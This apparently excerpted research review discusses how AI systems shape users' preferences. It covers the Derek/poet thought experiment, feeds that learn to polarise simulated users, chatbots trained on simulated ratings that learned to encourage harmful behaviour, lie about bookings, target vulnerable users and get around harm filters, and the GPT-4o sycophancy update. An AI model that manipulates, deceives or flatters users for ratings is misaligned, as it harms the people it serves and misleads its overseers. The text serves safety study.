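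A nudge has to pass the test again afterwards. If unhappy Derek also gives his present self three quarters of the weight, he scores the plan −15, and the nudge fails. So ambitious Derek could reasonably choose poetry for himself, but the assistant shouldn't push him into it. This distinction seems sensible, and it is missing from all eight objectives. But it depends on asking Derek while he is still a poet, since he would approve again as soon as the assistant let him go.

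Pettigrew also allows people to divide the weight equally among their selves. If we count one self per step, the weights depend on the plan, because a plan with more steps as a poet contains more unhappy selves. With k steps as a poet out of H, the score is

$$10k\cdot\frac{H-k}{H}-10k\cdot\frac{k}{H}=\frac{10k(H-2k)}{H}$$

Over four steps, this gives 5 for one step as a poet, 0 for two and −15 for three. The best plan makes Derek a poet for one step, or for a quarter of the time in a longer interaction. This is an odd compromise, in which Derek is miserable for a quarter of his life because his ambitious selves outnumber the others.

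The verdict also depends on the size of the ratings. Under the eight objectives, it made no difference whether unhappy Derek rated a poet's life −10 or −1,000. If ambitious Derek rates each step as a poet +a and unhappy Derek rates it −b, the verdict on the three-step plan now flips at

$$w=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If unhappy Derek gives a rating of −30, the threshold falls from ½ to ¼. It makes sense for worse misery to count for more, but this works only if a point means the same to both selves, and we can't establish that by learning from their choices.

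Someone then has to set the weights, and Pettigrew offers considerations but no formula. People have some obligation to give weight to every self, unless they find its values morally abhorrent, and perhaps extra weight to the selves a decision will affect most. That favours unhappy Derek. But people may also give less weight to a future self they barely recognise, which favours ambitious Derek. An outsider could estimate someone's weights from what they say and their past choices, though Pettigrew admits that this is hard and that many people have never settled on any weights.

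An assistant could also change the weights, which are part of Derek's cognitive state because they affect what he approves of. If the assistant persuaded unhappy Derek to give his old ambition three quarters of the weight, he would score the plan +15 instead of −15, and the nudge would pass both before and after.

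## Do trained systems behave as the examples predict?

The results for clickbait and the writer's curse were calculated, so they don't show whether ordinary training would produce the same policies. The examples also assume that a single action can change how someone rates everything afterwards, and real people may be much harder to change. In clickbait, the harm lowers the user's later ratings, so optimizing for long-term reward discourages it, but other harms may never affect the reward.

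### Feeds that learned to polarise simulated users

Early evidence on training came from simulated recommenders. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) built a political feed that makes 30 recommendations to each user. Every item comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the feed receives a reward of 1 for each click. Each of the five simulated users has a hidden probability of clicking on each kind of item. The "strong left" user, for example, starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others.

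The researchers gave the feed one way to change people. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the other side, they become more likely to click on their own side's items from then on, up to a limit of 75%. This is a crude version of a field research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more partisan. The feed can't change the centrist user.

The feed, trained with Q-learning, followed a three-phase policy for partisan users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed different items to identify the user's side. It then mostly showed items from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half, it switched to the user's own side and collected the extra clicks. It showed the centrist user only centrist items. The same phases appeared when the researchers tested the feed on partisan users it had not been trained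 on.

A rough calculation shows why this earns more clicks. Suppose each right-wing item multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by 1.2. Four of them are then enough to raise it from 40% to the limit of 75%. A feed of 30 left-wing items would get an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks, while one with four right-wing items followed by 26 left-wing items would get 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9. As with the user who gets hooked on clickbait, the feed gets lower ratings at the start but turns the user into someone who gives higher ones later.

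Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much simpler feed, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned about as much reward as the trained one. They see this as further cause for concern, because training kept producing the harmful policy although a safer one was almost as good. But the simple feed also does harm. Its ten random items include about three from the opposing side, which in the calculation above would raise the user's 40% to 69%. Some of its reward probably comes from polarising people by accident, so the comparison doesn't show that a feed could earn as much without polarising them.

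### A penalty for moving people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates a more elaborate user, whose taste is a direction on a circle. The user engages more with items that point in a similar direction. Over time, their taste drifts towards what is convenient given what they expect the feed to offer, an idea from economics. Users whose tastes lie in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a feed can please them more reliably.

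The researchers trained a myopic feed and a far-sighted one to maximise engagement, then scored what users consumed against three sets of tastes: their tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a feed that picked items at random. These scores are close to real-time, initial and natural reward, with the random feed as the inaction baseline. The researchers also trained versions of both feeds on all three scores, weighted equally, which penalises a feed for moving users away from their initial tastes and from those they would have developed with the random feed.

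| Feed | Scored by tastes at the time | Scored by initial tastes | Scored by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted feed earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one by driving users into one small region of the circle. The content it showed them was worth almost nothing by their initial tastes. The myopic feed moved users in the same direction, but less strongly, so a short horizon reduced the influence without removing it.

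The penalty worked, but the far-sighted feed lost 30% of its engagement and ended up below the ordinary myopic feed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would notice it. The feed's improvement on two scores is also unsurprising, since they were part of its reward. Whether it is a better feed depends on whether those scores are good measures, and initial reward was a poor measure for both Derek and the news reader.

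The more useful result is that a model predicted fairly well how users' tastes would develop under a feed it had no data on. A company can't see its users' tastes, only what it showed them and what they chose, so the researchers trained the model on 7,500 simulated histories containing only that information. They then trained new feeds entirely inside this model. When they tested these feeds on the true simulated users, the penalised feed again did far better, with a combined score of 15.52 compared with 3.36. The model's predictions for the harmful feeds were too favourable, but it ranked the feeds in the right order, which is what someone deciding whether to launch one would need.

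### What simulated users can show

In both studies, the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated people change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive. The simulations therefore show that standard learning algorithms can find an opportunity to change people when there is one, but not whether such an opportunity exists on a real platform or how large it is.

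Tests on simulated users are more informative when a safeguard fails than when it succeeds. If a safeguard can't protect a simulated person with one simple weakness, there is little reason to trust it with real people, who have many. But a safeguard may succeed only because the simulation left out a weakness that would have made it fail.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose makers had already trained it to behave safely. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot to produce more of the first and fewer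 of the second. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the roughly 130,000 opening situations, which were of four kinds.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| therapy | wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | encourage it |
| booking | wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | say it has made the booking, or talk the user out of it |
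| advice | is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling | play down the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
| politics | asks a question that reveals their views | agree, however extreme the views are |

This behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction is thinking of selling medicine taken from work. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

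So training can find policies that exploit people's ratings, even when the starting model has had safety training that works against such policies. But in most of these settings the person doesn't change. The user in the therapy setting, for example, wants encouragement and rates it highly throughout. Williams and colleagues therefore call this *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes in what people want. If someone's ratings never change, it doesn't matter whether a designer uses the initial or final ones. These conversations therefore test whether approval is a good measure of what helps people. They don't address Carroll and colleagues' question, which is whether to count a person's approval from before or after their preferences change.

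The booking setting is the closest to clickbait. The user can't see that the tool has failed, so a false confirmation earns a good rating straight away. The user is disappointed only at the airport, after the last rating, just as the news reader becomes disillusioned too late to affect a myopic feed.

In the advice setting, the user does change. If the chatbot persuades them to try gambling, they have a good time and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. This is the hooked user example with a horizon of two steps, and the chatbot learned to hook the user. The researchers concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so well so quickly, although they think it may be true of some people in the short term.

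They also trained chatbots on conversations of up to ten steps, where the theory predicts more scope for influence. Training became unstable, and the chatbots were not much more harmful than those trained on one or two steps. Training methods have improved a lot since 2024, so this result is only weak evidence about present systems. Still, the study provides no evidence of a chatbot learning the slow influence that a long horizon would reward.

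### Finding the vulnerable two per cent

Most people who tell a therapist about an addiction don't want to be encouraged to continue it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, some of whom rewarded encouragement while the rest rewarded responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and treated the other 98% appropriately.

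The chatbot told vulnerable users apart from others by a short profile, which stood in for what a chatbot might remember from earlier conversations. Vulnerable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while other users' profiles implied that they made their own decisions. In a pair of otherwise almost identical profiles, changing these traits changed the reply.

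To address the objection that they had practically told the chatbot whom to manipulate, the researchers ran further experiments in which half the users were vulnerable. In one, the vulnerable users' profiles suggested a love of red, and the other users' profiles suggested a love of blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who loved red even faster than it had the gullible users. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first.

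In another experiment, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could identify vulnerable users only from what they said next. It encouraged harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

These results only partly address the objection, because it is much easier to target half of all users than 2% of them. Suppose that encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. Encouraging someone then raises the expected rating only if they are more likely than not to be vulnerable. When half of all users are vulnerable, the slightest clue is enough. When only 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the chatbot needs a clue more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. A profile that always identifies vulnerable users is enough, but the hints in one short exchange probably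 aren't. The experiments don't cover the most realistic case, a small minority with only faint signs of vulnerability.

A real chatbot might still gather enough evidence over months of conversation. In a forum post about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers add that the number of vulnerable users may matter more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris, and even the smallest minorities of a popular product's users could number in the millions.

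### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up three quarters of the total, the chatbot remained almost as harmful in the therapy setting. But it scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

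The tests were poor at detecting the problem. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than it had before training, which makes sense because nothing in the test questions suggested that a vulnerable person was asking them.

The researchers then used another language model to remove any of the best-rated conversations that looked harmful before training. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed every conversation that scored above 2. These filters often helped, but none solved the problem, and the filtering failed in two ways.

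In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost everything the chatbot wrote in the therapy setting. The forum post suggests that slightly more indulgent replies still got slightly better ratings among the conversations that passed, and that the chatbot extrapolated from this pattern to replies far worse than any it had been rewarded for. If this explanation is right, developers can't make a set of ratings safe just by deleting the worst examples.

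In the booking and advice settings, the filter caught outright lies about bookings but little that was subtler, so the chatbot stopped lying and began to discourage people from booking. When one user wanted tickets for an international film festival, the chatbot remarked that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. This is arguably worse than lying, because the user would eventually have discovered a lie.

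When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They had never rewarded it for any particular reasoning. They interpret the result cautiously, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches a reply.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll (2024) was asked whether developers could train a separate model to spot vulnerable users and leave their ratings out of the training data. He thought this might help, because the chatbot's reasoning sometimes named the trait that made a user exploitable. It wouldn't help with bookings, where every user is equally unable to see the error.

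### Disputes about the evidence

One critic said online that the paper's language was too strong for a toy demonstration with simulated users, and that its main lesson was simply not to let people rate the chatbot they're using. Micah Carroll agreed that an early draft had misused the word "scheming", which alignment researchers use for something more specific, and had described an increase in one flattery score as small when it wasn't. He defended the rest, arguing that the simulated ratings needn't be typical as long as a few real users give ratings like them.

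The critic also cited an earlier experiment in which language models tampered with their own reward only 7 times in tens of thousands of trials. Carroll guessed that the difference lies in how easy the behaviour is to discover. A chatbot can become a little more flattering, get a slightly better rating, and then go a little further, whereas a model that never tries to edit its reward function never gets the reward that would reinforce doing so. This seems plausible, and it suggests that training will produce gradual forms of influence more readily than those that need a big first step. Derek's assistant would be somewhere in between, since it could begin with mild encouragement, but a single mild remark wouldn't be enough to turn him into a poet.

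Evidence from real people would help settle whether trained systems behave as the examples predict. Williams and colleagues cited one such study. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that the models' answers were right, without improving the answers. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer.

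That study now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the reading task, for instance, the training code cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, the sign of misleading behaviour disappeared and the model's accuracy went up. They didn't repeat the part with human judges. The original study's first author maintains that limited information is a realistic condition. Carroll also co-wrote the chatbot study that had relied on the criticised work, which makes the critique more credible. The critics still believe that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this study measured it.

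### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran something like the chatbot experiment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

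Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is the best real example of the first half of the clickbait problem. Users' immediate ratings favoured a chatbot that OpenAI itself judged to be bad for them, and OpenAI was misled because it took those ratings seriously. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says, as the example would suggest, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

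OpenAI withdrew the flattering chatbot update after a few days, so nobody can tell how users would have changed. They might have grown tired of the flattery and trusted the chatbot less, like the news reader, or become attached to it, like the hooked user. Their later ratings would have corrected the mistake in the first case and made it worse in the second.

Besides adding the thumbs-up signal, the update changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI didn't isolate their effect.

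### Feeds and adverts in use

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed of the newest posts from accounts each person followed. The ranking showed people more angry posts and more hostility towards the other political side. When asked, users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them.

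This supports one assumption of the clickbait problem, that a system can earn reward from content people wouldn't choose on reflection. However, the audit compares two judgements by the same person at the same time, while the clickbait problem compares a person before and after they lose trust. The audit also found that ranking posts by what users say they want reduced anger and hostility, but could leave people seeing more of what they already agreed with.

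The best evidence that people lose trust comes from advertising. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) showed groups of Google search users different adverts for a period, then showed everyone the same adverts and compared how often each group clicked. People who had seen worse adverts had learned to ignore adverts, and people who had seen better ones had become more willing to click.

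This is very close to disillusionment, and here the harm did reduce the reward, because ignored adverts earn nothing. Google responded much as a far-sighted feed would, by giving more weight to quality when choosing adverts and halving the number of adverts on its mobile search pages.

But trust could rise as well as fall in the experiment, which contradicts the model. A feed has less reason to avoid clickbait if users who have stopped clicking may start again. It could even alternate, using good articles to build trust and then exploiting it with bad ones.

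### How far people move

Neither the audit nor the advertising study shows how much a system can change what people value. An experiment on persuasion would come closer. For instance, researchers could have a chatbot covertly argue against people's views for several weeks and measure how much their opinions changed.

A small average effect in such an experiment would be only partly reassuring. If 2% of people moved by 50 percentage points and nobody else moved, the average would be 1 point. The chatbot study is a reason to take this possibility seriously, since a system trained on ratings could learn to concentrate on those 2%.

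Even a large change of opinion on one subject would be much smaller than the change in Bob. Someone who has changed their mind about one economic policy still rates most news, food and careers as they did before. The conspiracy theories turn Bob's −100 into +100 in a single step, and neither the audit nor the advertising study found anything like that. The examples use one action to produce a change that would probably take many, if it happened at all.

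### When influence is weak or slow

It would be natural to conclude that the examples exaggerate the danger. For clickbait, though, weaker influence can make the system behave worse. Suppose that an item of clickbait destroys a normal user's trust only with probability q, and otherwise leaves the user unchanged. Clickbait earns 3 more than news straight away. If trust is lost, each later step earns 4 less, because news is then worth 1 instead of 5. In an endless interaction with discount factor γ, news is the better choice only if

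$$q\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}>3,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{3(1-\gamma)}{4\gamma}$$

With q = 1, this gives the earlier threshold of γ = 3/7. With γ = 0.9, news is better only if each item of clickbait has more than an 8.3% chance of destroying the user's trust. If the chance is lower, even a feed that gives future reward this much weight shows clickbait until the trust is gone.

For the user whom clickbait hooks, the effect is the reverse. Clickbait costs the feed 2 at first and gains it 3 at every later step if the user becomes hooked, so the feed tries it only if

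$$q>\frac{2(1-\gamma)}{3\gamma}$$

which is 7.4% when γ = 0.9. If people are hard to hook, the feed leaves them alone.

So if people turn out to be hard to change, that is reassuring about systems that must give up reward now to change someone later, like the feed that polarises its users. It is not reassuring about systems that do harm as a side effect of earning immediate reward, because a slow effect on the person removes the only thing restraining those systems.

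Derek's assistant is in the second position under initial reward. A push doesn't reduce the assistant's reward, and if it has probability q of making Derek a poet, it adds 10q to the assistant's expected reward. The assistant therefore keeps pushing however small q is, and weak persuasion only delays the result.

### Testing the writer's curse

None of these experiments tests the writer's curse. Most of them involve a system that follows people's current ratings, and such a system would stop pushing Derek as soon as he gave it a thumbs-down. The writer's curse requires a system that keeps serving an aim after the person has given it up. The penalised feed of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues uses initial tastes as part of its reward, and its simulated users can drift far enough to dislike what they originally wanted. But the reward gives equal weight to users' current tastes, so the result doesn't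 show what a feed would do if it served the initial tastes alone.

Measuring how far a system can shift someone's opinions would also capture only part of the risk. In the model, one action makes Derek a poet and unhappy, but in life these would have different causes. The assistant would only have to talk him into taking up poetry, and living as a poet would then change how he felt. Leaving a job, for example, can change someone far more than any argument, so a person whose opinions are hard to shift could still be at risk.

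A proper test would need people with a lasting ambition and an assistant that helps them pursue it for months. Researchers could ask participants at the start how they would rate each week spent on the ambition, including weeks they don't enjoy, then ask again each week and after the end. They would randomly give each participant either an assistant that keeps to the original goal or one that adjusts to each week's ratings. With modest ambitions, such as learning an instrument or writing every day, the experiment would do little harm. It would be hard to tell someone who has stopped wanting to write from someone who still wants to but has had a bad week.
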